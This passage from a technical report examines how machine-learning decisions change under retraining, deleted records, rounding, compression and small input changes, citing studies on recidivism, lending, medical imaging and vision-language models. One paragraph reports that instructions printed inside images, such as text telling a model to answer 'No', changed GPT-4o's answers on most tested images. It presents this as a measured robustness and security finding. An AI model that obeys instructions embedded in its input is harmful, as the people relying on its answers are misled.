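The disagreements are concentrated near the threshold partly because the researchers measured each person's distance from it as an average over all the models. When models split on a person, some scores fall above the threshold and others below it, so they tend to be near it. But they don't have to be, as the lender's applicant D shows, and the 78 models agreed almost perfectly on the people far from the threshold.

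### Why COMPAS and RisCanvi give different answers

The models in both studies predicted reoffending and were wrong about a third of the time or slightly more. Yet predictions were effectively arbitrary for nearly a quarter of the COMPAS cases, while the RisCanvi models were unanimous about nearly 70% of people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra constraints may have contributed to this difference. Every model in their pool had to have non-negative weights and small gaps between groups, whereas models in earlier studies only had to be accurate.

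The suggestion is plausible, but the reasoning behind it is incomplete. Removing models from a pool can't increase the number of people for whom at least one model's decision differs, but it can raise or lower the average agreement between pairs of models, depending on which models remain. Repeating the search on the same releases without the constraints would test the suggestion directly, but Singh and Castillo do not report doing this.

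Cooper and colleagues ran several types of model on the same data without any such constraints, so their results provide an indirect test. The table shows the share of test cases with self-consistency below 0.75. It gives both values where the share differed between the two groups in a dataset (by sex or race).

| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | Random forests | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
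| COMPAS | 6,167 | 22–23% | 54% | 62–64% |
| Old Adult | 30,162 | 2–4% | 11–28% | 18–38% |
| Taiwan credit card default | 30,000 | 2–3% | 24–28% | 57–60% |
| California income | 195,665 | 1% | 32–35% | 49–51% |

On COMPAS, switching from random forests to logistic regression cuts the share of unstable cases by more than half. On the larger datasets, logistic regression has almost no unstable cases, while decision trees have many even with data on nearly 200,000 people. RisCanvi's points systems are weighted sums with a threshold, like logistic regression, so the random forest figures are the wrong comparison for them. The exhaustive search by Marx and colleagues also suggests that linear models are more stable. Even on COMPAS, no linear model within one point of the best changed more than 17% of the best model's decisions.

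Two other differences also make agreement more likely in the Catalan study. Its models learned 43 weights from 10,135 releases, while Cooper's COMPAS models had 404 features for 6,167 people, so they had far less data per feature. Singh and Castillo also trained all 78 models on the same releases, whereas Cooper and colleagues gave every model a different sample. The constraints may well have had some effect, but the type of model, the amount of data per feature and the source of variation could together account for much of the gap, and no experiment has yet separated these factors. A lender or prison service can therefore learn little about its own system from one study's figure, even if the system studied predicts the same thing.

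### Labels, missing values and rounding

A training label records what happened to a person but not how likely it was. A borrower who had an 80% chance of repaying may be recorded as a default. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) studies what would change if the same people had, by chance, had different outcomes. Suppose a lender's file contains 25 borrowers with exactly the same features as an applicant, and each had a 50% chance of repaying. The recorded repayment rate will typically differ from the true 50% by ten percentage points. With 2,500 such borrowers, it would typically differ by one point.

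George and colleagues define a person's *regret* as the variance of their predicted probability across models retrained on redrawn labels. Nobody can lend to the same people again under the same conditions, so they simulate new outcomes. They train a model, treat its predicted probabilities as true, and use them to draw a new label at random for every past case. They then retrain on the new labels, repeat the drawing and retraining many times, and measure how much each person's prediction varies. They expect regret to be larger for people whose true probability is near one half and for people with few similar cases in the data.

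The procedure relies on the model it is supposed to test, a weakness they acknowledge. A model that gives everyone a probability of exactly 0 or 1 would produce the same labels in every redraw, so its estimated regret would be zero however unreliable it was.

Choices made before training also affect how often models' predictions conflict. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, compared ways of filling in missing values in a dataset for predicting income. Depending on the method, between 14% and 24% of people could get conflicting predictions from equally acceptable models. Ganesh and colleagues designed some of the methods to raise or lower that share, so the range shows what a developer could bring about, not what usually happens. They also show that a low share isn't always a good sign. If the limit on acceptable error stays fixed, data that are harder to classify can leave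 fewer models within the limit, and therefore fewer conflicts.

Even a finished model can give different answers on different machines, because computer chips differ in how finely they round numbers and in the order in which they add them. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, the records and the threshold fixed and changed only this arithmetic. One of their classifiers, a language model with 4 billion parameters, made 204,204 decisions on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. Standard 32-bit arithmetic, strictly applied, changed none of the decisions on any of three graphics processors. A faster format that rounds more coarsely flipped 41 decisions on one NVIDIA processor and 39 on another, or about one in 5,000 on each. The overlap that Zhang and Chu report implies that only about 22 people had their decisions flipped on both.

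Rounding alone changed none of the fairness verdicts in the tests the researchers had planned in advance, but compressing a model had larger effects. When they ran a language model with 24 billion parameters in an 8-bit format that companies use to save money, it classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%, so at least 9% of the decisions changed. The compressed version passed an audit by sex that the original had failed, but it failed one of the audit's two criteria again when the researchers made both versions select the same number of people. Compression had mainly moved the decision boundary, without making the model fairer. Ordinary rounding causes very little inconsistency compared with retraining, but a company that compresses a model should compare the decisions case by case, as it would after an update.

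### Voting and abstaining

A natural remedy is to keep all the trained models, which together are called an ensemble, and use their majority answer. The majority answer of 101 models changes less from one training run to the next than a single model's answer does. But this doesn't help a person on whom the models split 51 to 50, because another 101 models could easily split the other way.

Cooper and colleagues therefore let their ensemble abstain. It classifies a person only if the self-consistency of the models' predictions for that person is at least 0.75, which allows at most 14 of the 101 models to disagree with the majority. On COMPAS, single random forests misclassified 36% to 37% of people. The abstaining ensemble misclassified 23% to 24% of the people it classified, but it abstained on 54% of all people. A second version, which replaced each of the 101 models with an ensemble of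 51, abstained on only 11% and had an error rate of 30% to 32%.

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from leaving out the difficult cases. On Old Adult, a single random forest had an error rate of 17%. The abstaining ensemble's error rate was 8% on the people it answered and close to 40% on the people it declined. The second version answered about 96% of people and had an error rate of 14%. So voting reduced the error rate by about three points, and the rest of the drop to 8% came from passing the difficult cases to somebody else. The accuracy of the whole system depends on how well that person decides, which the experiment didn't measure.

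Abstention can also affect some groups more than others. On Old Adult, the ensemble of forests abstained for 28% of men and 11% of women. Cooper and colleagues found such differences to be rare, and they argue that abstaining unevenly is better than predicting more arbitrarily for one group. On COMPAS, the ensemble abstained equally often for white and non-white people, but the gap between the two groups in the share predicted to reoffend was 24 percentage points, compared with 13 for single forests.

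Lockfisch and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which an ensemble of two, five or ten networks answered only if all of them agreed. In 18 of the 20 combinations, two ten-network ensembles gave matching answers more often than two single networks did. For one design on CT scans, for example, the rate rose from 93.3% to 95.9%. The exceptions were two designs on breast ultrasounds, the smallest dataset. These figures are conservative because an image that either ensemble declined does not count as a match.

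If an ensemble gives a diagnosis only when all its networks agree, the random seeds used in training partly determine which patients get one. Suppose that 10% of all the networks a hospital could have trained would classify a certain patient differently from the rest. The probability that ten randomly chosen networks agree about her is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If two hospitals train separate ensembles of ten, there is about a 45% chance that one gives her an automatic diagnosis and the other refers her to a doctor. That is much better than two opposite diagnoses, provided that a doctor is available and the delay does little harm.

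### Giving everyone the lowest risk

Singh and Castillo object that ensembles are harder to interpret, which matters when a prison has to justify a risk score. They propose keeping all 78 points systems and giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of them assigns, so that every score comes from a single readable points system. They justify this by the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant, and recommend the rule for punitive decisions, where overestimating the risk harms the individual.

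In a test on the 2019 releases, a single points system from the initial search wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not reoffend and missed 17% of those who did. The lowest-risk rule wrongly flagged 28% and missed 31%. Of the 1,881 people, 29% reoffended, so the rule wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people but missed about 75 more reoffenders. RisCanvi's current model is far more lenient than either and missed 84% of reoffenders.

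The rule raised overall accuracy from 65% to 71%, but balanced accuracy, which weights reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally, rose only from 70.0% to 70.6%. Overall accuracy overstates the improvement because the rule mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other, and most people don't reoffend. The training file also gave a lenient rule an advantage. For people released from 2015 to 2018, Singh and Castillo could not yet confirm who had stayed out of prison for five years, so they included only those who had reoffended. By their figures, about 55% of the people in the training file had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test. Models trained on such a file will tend to overestimate risk, and any lenient rule will correct some of that. Singh and Castillo name both factors as explanations for the rule's success.

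They found that the lowest-risk rule had higher balanced accuracy than ensembling, picking a model at random, or assigning the highest risk. Comparing it with a single model that uses a stricter threshold would better show whether the rule does anything beyond making the system more lenient, since a stricter threshold is a simpler way to trade false alarms for missed reoffenders.

As long as the pool stays the same, the rule keeps an inmate's score from depending on which of the 78 models the prison happened to choose. The score still depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a model can lower an inmate's score but never raise it, so a prison that expanded its pool from 78 models to 500 would be at least as lenient, and probably more so. Somebody has to decide how many models to include, and the models' accuracy doesn't determine that number.

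### Models that agree and are wrong

Models in the RisCanvi pool often make the same errors. If each model is wrong about 35% of people and two of them disagree on 9%, then both are wrong about the same person in roughly 31% of cases, or about seven in eight of each model's errors. Singh and Castillo also attribute the limited disagreement to largely overlapping errors.

Abstaining when models disagree doesn't catch errors that all the models share. On chest X-rays, Lockfisch and colleagues' ensembles gave more consistent answers than single networks but still answered the images that every network got wrong. Training more networks of the same kind doesn't help if they share the cause of the error, such as a missing feature or a mistake in the labels. The lender could train 1,000 models and still decline applicant E, because no feature records the applicant's parental leave.

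Models that agree on ordinary test cases can still disagree on other cases. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) compared models that came from the same training process and did equally well on a held-out test. The models' results diverged on stress tests, which are sets of cases that differ from the training data in a known way. They call a training process underspecified if the data and the test score don't determine which of these models it will produce. Repeated training can reveal these differences only if the test includes the kinds of cases on which the models differ.

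## Experiments on outliers and rare cases

A classifier learns about a common kind of case from thousands of training records and about a rare kind from a handful. Its decisions on rare cases therefore depend more on which records the developer happened to collect. Researchers study this by deleting records, retraining the model and checking whose decisions change.

### One past borrower decides a loan

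Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a nearest-neighbor rule, which predicts that each applicant will have the same outcome as the most similar past borrower. Applicant D, the surgeon in a new job, has an income of 1.00 and a tenure of 0.10. Only one borrower in the lender's file is much like her.

| Past borrower | Income | Tenure | Distance from D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.05 | repaid |
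| G | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | defaulted |
| H | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.49 | defaulted |

The rule approves D because F repaid. If F had borrowed from another bank, G would be the closest match and the rule would decline D. It would also decline D if a clerk had mistakenly recorded F's loan as a default. An applicant whose 20 nearest borrowers all repaid would still be approved if one of them were missing from the file.

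Retraining makes the decision on D less reliable. About 37% of bootstrap resamples leave F out, and models trained on those will decline D if the nearest remaining borrowers defaulted. Models trained on the other 63% will approve her. Two retrained models would then agree about her only 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²), barely more than the 50% expected from two coin flips.

The lender could make the decision more stable by taking a majority vote of the three nearest borrowers. G and H would then outvote F, and the rule would decline D whether or not F was in the file. But that decision would be based on two people who earn much less than D does, and it would be wrong if surgeons in new jobs usually repay.

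### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that to be as accurate as possible, a learner often has to let single training records decide how it classifies rare cases. He observes that a class usually contains many subtypes. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species from different angles. A few subtypes are common, and a long tail of others are each rare but together make up a large share of all cases.

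The learner has no advance information about how common each subtype is, and it often can't predict a subtype's label without an example. In a file of 1,000 borrowers, some subtypes will appear exactly once. If surgeons in new jobs are one in 1,000 applicants, learning from F can improve about one in every 1,000 future decisions, but if they are one in a million, it gains almost nothing. The lender can't tell which is true, because its file has one such record either way. To learn from the useful single records, the learner also has to fit outliers and some mislabeled records.

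Feldman measures this with a difference between two probabilities:

memorization of an example = P(correct on it after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it)

Under the nearest-neighbor rule, F's value is 1 because the rule classifies F correctly when F is in the file, but would copy G's label and get F wrong if F were removed.

One numerical example has 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training examples. The subtypes follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones of their subtype. With ten classes, even the best possible learner gets about 15% of new cases wrong, because it has to guess on subtypes it has never seen. The error rate is about seven percentage points higher for a learner that doesn't fit its training examples well.

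The argument is weaker for loans than for photographs. It assumes that the other data reveal little about many of the subtypes, but surgeons may repay much as other well-paid professionals do. One repaid loan is also weak evidence that similar people will repay, whereas a photograph labeled as a bird almost certainly shows one. Feldman's extension to unreliable labels shows that ignoring single examples adds less error as the recorded label becomes less certain. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far some theoretical results on the need for memorization apply to more typical datasets.

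### Deleting training images

Testing the argument directly would require retraining a network many times without each training example in turn, which would take millions of runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 on the smaller CIFAR-100. Each network was trained on a random 70% of the training images, so any given image was missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks. For every pair of a training image and a test image, Feldman and Zhang could then compare how often networks trained with and without the training image classified the test image correctly.

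A training image and a test image counted as a pair if the model had substantially memorized the training image and training on it raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, 1,462 test images (2.9%) depended this much on at least one training image, and 1,298 of those depended on only one. On CIFAR-100, 888 test images (8.9%) depended this much on at least one training image, and 774 of those depended on only one.

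Feldman and Zhang then deleted all the influential training images from CIFAR-100 at once. Accuracy fell from 72% to 45% on the test images that depended on them, but by only 2.5 points on the whole test set, and the dependent images accounted for nearly all of that drop. The deleted images were therefore useful mainly for classifying a few similar images, as the long-tail argument predicts.

But in most of these pairs, the one record changes the odds of an answer without determining it. More than 80% of the influences were below 40 points. The pairs above 40 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which Feldman and Zhang describe as artifacts of data collection. A lender's file would contain fewer such pairs, except where the same person borrowed twice.

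Later work has mostly extended the finding. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts its results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples also help with new combinations of features. However, *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, notes that some memorized examples have no significant effect on any test case.

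### Removing one person

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, asked whether deleting one person's training record changes decisions about other people. They define a person's leave-one-out unfairness as the highest probability that the person's prediction changes, over all possible deletions of one record.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network on the census income data that Cooper and colleagues also used. The network predicted, with a score of 0.87, that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a college degree earned more than $50,000. The researchers then removed one person from the training data, a 39-year-old service worker with an 11th-grade education, and retrained the network. The new network predicted that the woman earned $50,000 or less. In all, 603 predictions changed, about 2% of the dataset.

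The full experiment repeated this with 100 different deletions per dataset, or 25 for a task of matching photographs of faces. The researchers fixed the random seed and switched off other sources of randomness where they could. About 7% of people in a German credit dataset got a different prediction after at least one deletion, as did about 10% in the census data. The figure for face matching was 77%, but its training program also drew new pairs of faces at random as it ran, so the deletions were not the only cause. Linear models were much steadier on every task except face matching, and nearly all their changed predictions were for people close to the threshold. Neural networks also reversed predictions they had made with more than 90% confidence.

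The images in Feldman and Zhang's influential pairs look alike, while the man and the woman in the census example have no apparent connection, probably because the two studies used different methods. Feldman and Zhang averaged over thousands of networks, which leaves only the consistent effect of each image. Black and Fredrikson compared one pair of networks at a time, and a tiny change early in training can lead to a noticeably different network, much as a change of seed does. Deleting some other record might also have reversed the woman's prediction. Black and Fredrikson suggest that flexible networks are too sensitive to individual records, but with a fixed seed it is hard to distinguish that from general sensitivity to any disturbance. If a deletion reversed the same people's predictions under many different seeds, that would be evidence that the record itself was responsible.

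The study is therefore strong evidence that small changes in data can alter confident decisions, but weaker evidence about rare cases. It also shows that a remedy for one kind of brittleness can worsen another. On most datasets, training networks to resist small changes in their inputs roughly doubled the share of people affected by deletions.

Another remedy is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model. Black and Fredrikson prove that it also limits leave-one-out unfairness. It lowers accuracy, however, because a model that can't rely on single records can't learn from F. In an experiment Feldman cites, on photographs of house numbers, a model trained privately reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without differential privacy. Google PAIR, a research group that studies how people interact with AI, warns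 that accuracy can drop most for underrepresented groups.

None of these percentages measures how often such cases will arise in a lender's use. The 10% in the census data counts people affected by at least one of 100 deletions. Trying more deletions could raise that figure but not lower it, and a single deletion affects fewer people. Feldman and Zhang's shares depend on their 15-point cutoff and on the number of near-duplicates in each collection. Both studies used test cases from the same source as the training data, so a subtype missing from that source could not appear in the results. A lender's rate depends on how many of its applicants resemble only one or two past borrowers. To measure it, the lender would have to run deletions using its own records and recent applications.

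### Failures hidden by a good average

Excellent average performance can hide a model's failures on an important subtype, especially if nobody has labeled that subtype. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied a network for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

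The table compares results on subtypes with the overall result. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model finds.

| Task | Subtype | Share of positive cases | Result on subtype | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Drain visible | 80% | AUC 0.94 | AUC 0.87 |
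| Pneumothorax | No drain | 20% | AUC 0.77 | AUC 0.87 |
| Hip fracture | Subtle fracture | 6% | Sensitivity 90.0% | Sensitivity 98.1% |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Metal hardware | 11% | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.91 |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Degenerative disease | 43% | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.91 |

The pneumothorax result is the most worrying. The network did best on patients with a chest drain, apparently because it had learned to recognize the drain. These patients need the network least because they are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

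Rarity doesn't explain all of these failures. Metal hardware was uncommon but easy to see, and the network did very well on it. The network did worst on degenerative disease, the most common subtype in the dataset. The signs of this disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list low frequency, poor labels, subtle signs and spurious correlations as separate causes, and more than one can apply to the same patients.

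Such subtypes are hard to find. Doctors can list and label them in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can instead look for patterns in the errors, though a very rare subtype may produce too few errors to notice. Alternatively, a program can group the test cases by the network's internal representation of them (the numbers it computes from each image) and compare the groups' error rates. On the pneumothorax images, this method produced a high-error group in which 17% had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. It did not usefully separate the subtypes of bone and joint images.

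Researchers still consider the problem unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match recorded information such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a weakness in automatic grouping. Training encourages networks to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the diagnosis, so image differences that cause errors may barely appear in the internal representation.

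### More data and larger models

More data helps if it includes more cases like D. With ten such past borrowers in the file instead of one, a bootstrap resample would almost never miss them all. But a larger sample from the same population consists mostly of common cases and brings in new subtypes that appear only once. In Feldman's example, ten times as much data would reduce the share of examples that are alone in their subtype from 17% to about 2%. If there were five million subtypes instead of 50,000, the share would fall only from about 42% to 28%. The benefit depends on how many rare subtypes there are, which a developer can't observe directly.

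Black and Fredrikson found that the share of people affected by deletions from the training data did not fall with dataset size. This is only weak evidence that more data would not help, because the datasets they compared also differed in task and network. A proper test would enlarge one dataset and hold everything else fixed. For hidden stratification, the mix of images may matter more than their number. If four in five new pneumothorax images also show a drain, training rewards a network for detecting drains as much as before.

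For a lender, tabular foundation models are the most relevant test of larger pretrained models. These are large neural networks, such as TabPFN, that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. The lender supplies its labeled records and a new application, and the model predicts the outcome without further training. Deleting a borrower's record therefore can't change how the model was trained, but it still removes whatever that record contributed to the prediction.

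Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, measured how deleting one record changes the internal representations of these models. With 4,096 records, the change was about 0.5%, and it shrank as the number of records grew. This is reassuring for most applicants, but an average is a poor guide to what happens to someone like D. The study was testing a shortcut for estimating each record's influence and did not report how many decisions changed. It also used influence to find wrong labels, by searching for records whose label the rest of the data do not support. F's record fits that description. A lender that deleted every such record as a probable error could delete the only one that leads the model to the right decision on D's loan.

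Other results don't suggest that pretraining removes the problem. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that TabPFN returned identical predictions when run twice on the same input, but that its predictions changed when the researchers varied details irrelevant to the task. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets, and its contributors include researchers at Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. Foundation models did best on small datasets where the test cases were a random sample of the same data. Older methods, including combinations of decision trees, did better on very large datasets and on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. This comparison bears only indirectly on outliers, because a patient from a new hospital isn't necessarily a rare case. It used TabPFN-2.6, and Benihaddadene and colleagues have since worked with version 3.5, so the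 ranking may have changed.

Some classifiers convert each row of a table into text for a language model. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), tests of these models rarely compare them with a baseline that always predicts the most common class. Without that comparison, a good average score could come from a model that has learned nothing about the rarer class.

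### Outlier detection and its limits

Even if a model is unreliable on outliers, it may be possible to detect them. An outlier detector measures how far a new case is from the training data, using either the features or a network's internal representation, and flags the case if the distance exceeds a cutoff. The lender could then pass the application to a person instead of deciding automatically. A common method, local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density of the data around a case with the density around its neighbors. A distance from other applicants that is normal among high earners, who are sparse in the data, can therefore be unusual in a denser region.

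Whether D is flagged depends heavily on the detector's settings. A detector that uses only the nearest record would measure her distance to F, which is 0.05, and not flag her, even though her loan depends entirely on F. One that uses the three nearest would probably flag her. Detectors may also flag some groups more often than others. Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, modified LOF to distribute flags more evenly across groups defined by attributes such as gender and religion, in some cases with only a slight loss of detection quality.

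Better settings can't help a detector catch a failure that doesn't show up in what it measures. Applicant E, who is on parental leave, has an ordinary income and tenure, so a detector could flag her only by also flagging the many past borrowers with similar numbers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* reports the same weakness in medical imaging, where detectors find obvious outliers but miss subtle differences in how a hospital took the image, even when those differences make the classifier less accurate.

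An untreated pneumothorax is even harder to catch. The X-ray shows no drain, so for a network that relies on drains, it resembles the many X-rays of healthy lungs in the training data. The network can therefore give the patient a confidently low score without any detector flagging the case.

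## Experiments that change a case slightly

Researchers can keep one model, change a case slightly in a way that should not alter the right answer, and count how often the decision changes. Retraining and deletion experiments instead keep the case fixed and change the model.

### What should not matter, and who decides

Suppose the lender has a language model read each applicant's cover letter and recommend approval or refusal. To test whether wording affects the recommendation, the lender records the model's recommendations on 1,000 letters, writes ten reworded versions of each, and runs the model on all 10,000. The lender doesn't need repayment records, because the test only compares the model's recommendations with each other. A model that recommends refusing everyone would therefore pass, so a stability result means little without an accuracy figure.

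The lender can count changed decisions per letter or per applicant. Suppose it tests 10,000 reworded letters from 1,000 applicants, and 200 of the letters (2%) get a different decision. If those 200 letters come from 200 different applicants, rewording can change the outcome for 20% of applicants, but if they all come from the same 20, it can do so for only 2%. As with deletions, testing more versions can raise the number of affected applicants but can't lower it.

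Careful rewording preserves a letter's meaning, but lowering an applicant's tenure from 0.48 to 0.46, the difference between applicants A and B, changes a fact about her. Whether the lender may treat A and B differently over so small a gap is partly a legal question. When a change can legitimately affect the decision, a tester can instead check that it doesn't move the decision in the wrong direction. For example, raising only an applicant's income should not turn an approval into a refusal.

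Someone has to judge which changes are harmless, just as someone has to choose the distance in the Lipschitz condition. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, known as vision-language models, with changes that included rotating the picture by 30 degrees. Rotation should not affect whether the picture shows an elephant, but it can affect which ball is on the left.

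Another change was to print red text near the middle of the picture, such as an instruction to answer "No". For 92% of the images, GPT-4o changed its answer on at least one such version. No other kind of change affected more than 19%. The scene was still the same, so the right answer had not changed, but the model may have treated the words as part of its instructions. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the words' meaning from that of the visual change in a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Text that named an answer changed 19.2% of the model's answers, random characters in the same place changed 6.4%, and empty boxes changed 4.3%. Most of the effect therefore came from what the words meant. This is a security problem, but counting such text as a harmless edit makes the model look far less stable on ordinary pictures than it is.

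### One-pixel shifts and neighboring video frames

Early evidence came from image classifiers. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed 1,000 photographs to six trained networks, moved each photograph by one pixel, and checked whether the top answer changed. They applied the same shift to every image rather than searching for one that would fool the network. When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, the answer changed for up to about 30% of images. When they moved a crop within the original photograph, it changed for 5% to 14%. The crop figures are a better guide to ordinary use because the networks had learned from crops, not from small pictures on black.

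The result was surprising because these networks slide small pattern detectors across the whole image, so when an object moves, the detectors' responses should move with it. But to save computation, the networks keep only some of the responses. Suppose a detector responds only when an eye is exactly at its center, and the network keeps the responses at even-numbered pixels. The network then detects an eye at pixel 100 but misses one at pixel 101. By its last layers, one of the six networks kept only one position in 60 in each direction, so its output is guaranteed to stay exactly the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

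The networks' training had also included randomly placed crops of the images, a form of data augmentation (adding altered copies of training cases). Azulay and Weiss concluded that this makes a network's classifications stable under shifts only for images very similar to typical training images.

A shift made by software might not resemble anything a camera records, so Shankar, Dave and colleagues took their small changes from video in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019). They compared one frame from each of 3,139 videos with up to ten frames before it and ten after, about 0.3 seconds each way. Adjacent frames can differ a lot if an animal or the camera moves quickly, so four trained reviewers checked the pairs and removed about 19% of them, mostly because the label was wrong or the motion, background or blur had changed too much.

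The researchers then measured the accuracy of 45 classifiers in two ways, once on the original frame alone and once counting a video as correct only if the classifier was right about every similar frame. The median drop under the stricter measure was 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. Even the best network on the first collection fell from 84.8% to 70.2%.

The second accuracy is strict, since one error among about 20 frames fails the whole video. An earlier study that Shankar and colleagues describe measured ordinary accuracy on nearby frames, and its best classifiers lost only about 3%. Both figures can be right, and which one matters depends on the use. An app that labels a whole video could choose the most common label across its frames and would lose little accuracy, but a car that brakes on the basis of one frame can make a mistake whenever the classifier mislabels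 a single frame.

Attackers can cause more errors than random shifts or chance differences between frames. By searching for changes that people can't see but that mislead a particular network, they can make an otherwise accurate network fail on a large share of images. Such changes are unlikely to arise by accident, so they are a poor guide to everyday failure rates. But they show that a model can classify nearly every ordinary image correctly and still change its answer on almost identical images.

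### Newer vision models

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the one-pixel test in a more realistic form. When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new column enters on the other side. They imitated this by moving a crop within a larger photograph. ResNet-50, one of the designs from the 2018 experiment, kept its label after 94.5% of random one-pixel shifts. DINOv2, a much larger network that learned mostly from unlabeled photographs, kept it after 97.6%. For 93.5% of images, no one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label.

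A finer test gives a far worse result. Many systems use the list of numbers that DINOv2 computes from an image instead of a label, so Shifman and Weiss used those numbers to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For about 38% of images, at least one one-pixel shift changed which picture came up, while the label changed for only 6.5%. A photo search would therefore be affected more often than a classifier.

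Vision-language models change their answers more often, though on harder tasks and under larger shifts.

| Model | Change | Single changes that alter the answer | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Shift of one pixel | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | Shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 6% | 17% |
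| Qwen3-VL-2B | Small shifts | 6.2% | 16.8% |

The GPT-4o row comes from eight shifts of each of 560 images. If every shift had an independent 8% chance of changing the answer, about half of the images would have had at least one change. Only 19% did, and for those images about two in five shifts changed the answer. As with retraining, the instability is mainly in a minority of cases. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that models were more often right about images for which their answers were stable.

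These percentages may overstate the problem for two reasons. The 560 images come from a collection designed to expose models that answer without properly using the image, so the questions are harder than average for a model. A commercial service can also give different answers to identical requests, so some of GPT-4o's changes may be unrelated to the shift. That variation can't explain all the changes, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that the researchers ran with random sampling switched off, changed its answers almost as often. The GPT-4o version in the test dates from May 2024 and is several generations old. The Qwen3 figures are newer, but they are for a small model.

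It is unclear whether larger models are steadier. Wani and colleagues conclude that they are not, mainly because the numbers inside larger models changed at least as much as those inside smaller ones when the image changed. But in some model families, the larger models changed their answers less often. In tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, shifts changed at least one answer on 24% of images for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and on 17% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

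Average accuracy hides most of these changes because they cancel out. In the Qwen3-VL-2B experiment, shifting the image turned a right answer wrong 694 times and a wrong answer right 618 times, so total accuracy barely changed.

### Test suites for text

Replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so text has no equivalent of a one-pixel shift in an image. Developers therefore write behavioral test suites, an idea borrowed from software testing. Each small test in a suite checks one ability and has a stated expectation. An invariance test uses an edit that should not change the answer, such as replacing one first name with another in a loan application. A directional test uses an edit that should move the answer a particular way, such as changing "I have missed a payment" to "I have never missed a payment".

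Rosenfeld and colleagues describe CARETS, a suite of tests for models that answer questions about pictures. Some of the tests negate the question, which should reverse the answer. Others replace a word with a more general one or remove irrelevant parts of the picture, which should leave the answer unchanged.

A suite is most useful for finding out what kind of mistake a model makes. If the lender's model handles names correctly but ignores "never", the lender knows what to repair, which it could not learn from an overall accuracy of 94%. The overall pass rate is not an estimate of how often the model will fail in use, because it depends on how many tests of each kind the people who write the suite choose to include. A suite with 500 tests of negation and 50 of names would give a different pass rate from one with those numbers reversed.

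### Rewording a question for a language model

When companies use a general language model as a classifier, both the instructions and the case can be worded differently. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes when Rosenfeld and colleagues asked whether there were two monarch butterflies in an image, but no when they asked whether the image showed two monarch butterflies. Three studies from 2026 measured how common such reversals are, and their results seem to conflict.

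Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model rate how far current technology could automate thousands of work tasks, on a scale from 0 to 3. To check the ratings, they had another model write three new versions of the instructions and used each version to rate the same 1,000 tasks. For 99.8% of tasks, the three new ratings were within one level of each other.

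*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested language models on Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds for whom. Ten models answered reworded versions of 15 questions, and their consistency ranged from 67% to 93%. Epstein notes that this test used scripts separate from the benchmark's own software, which cannot reproduce the figures.

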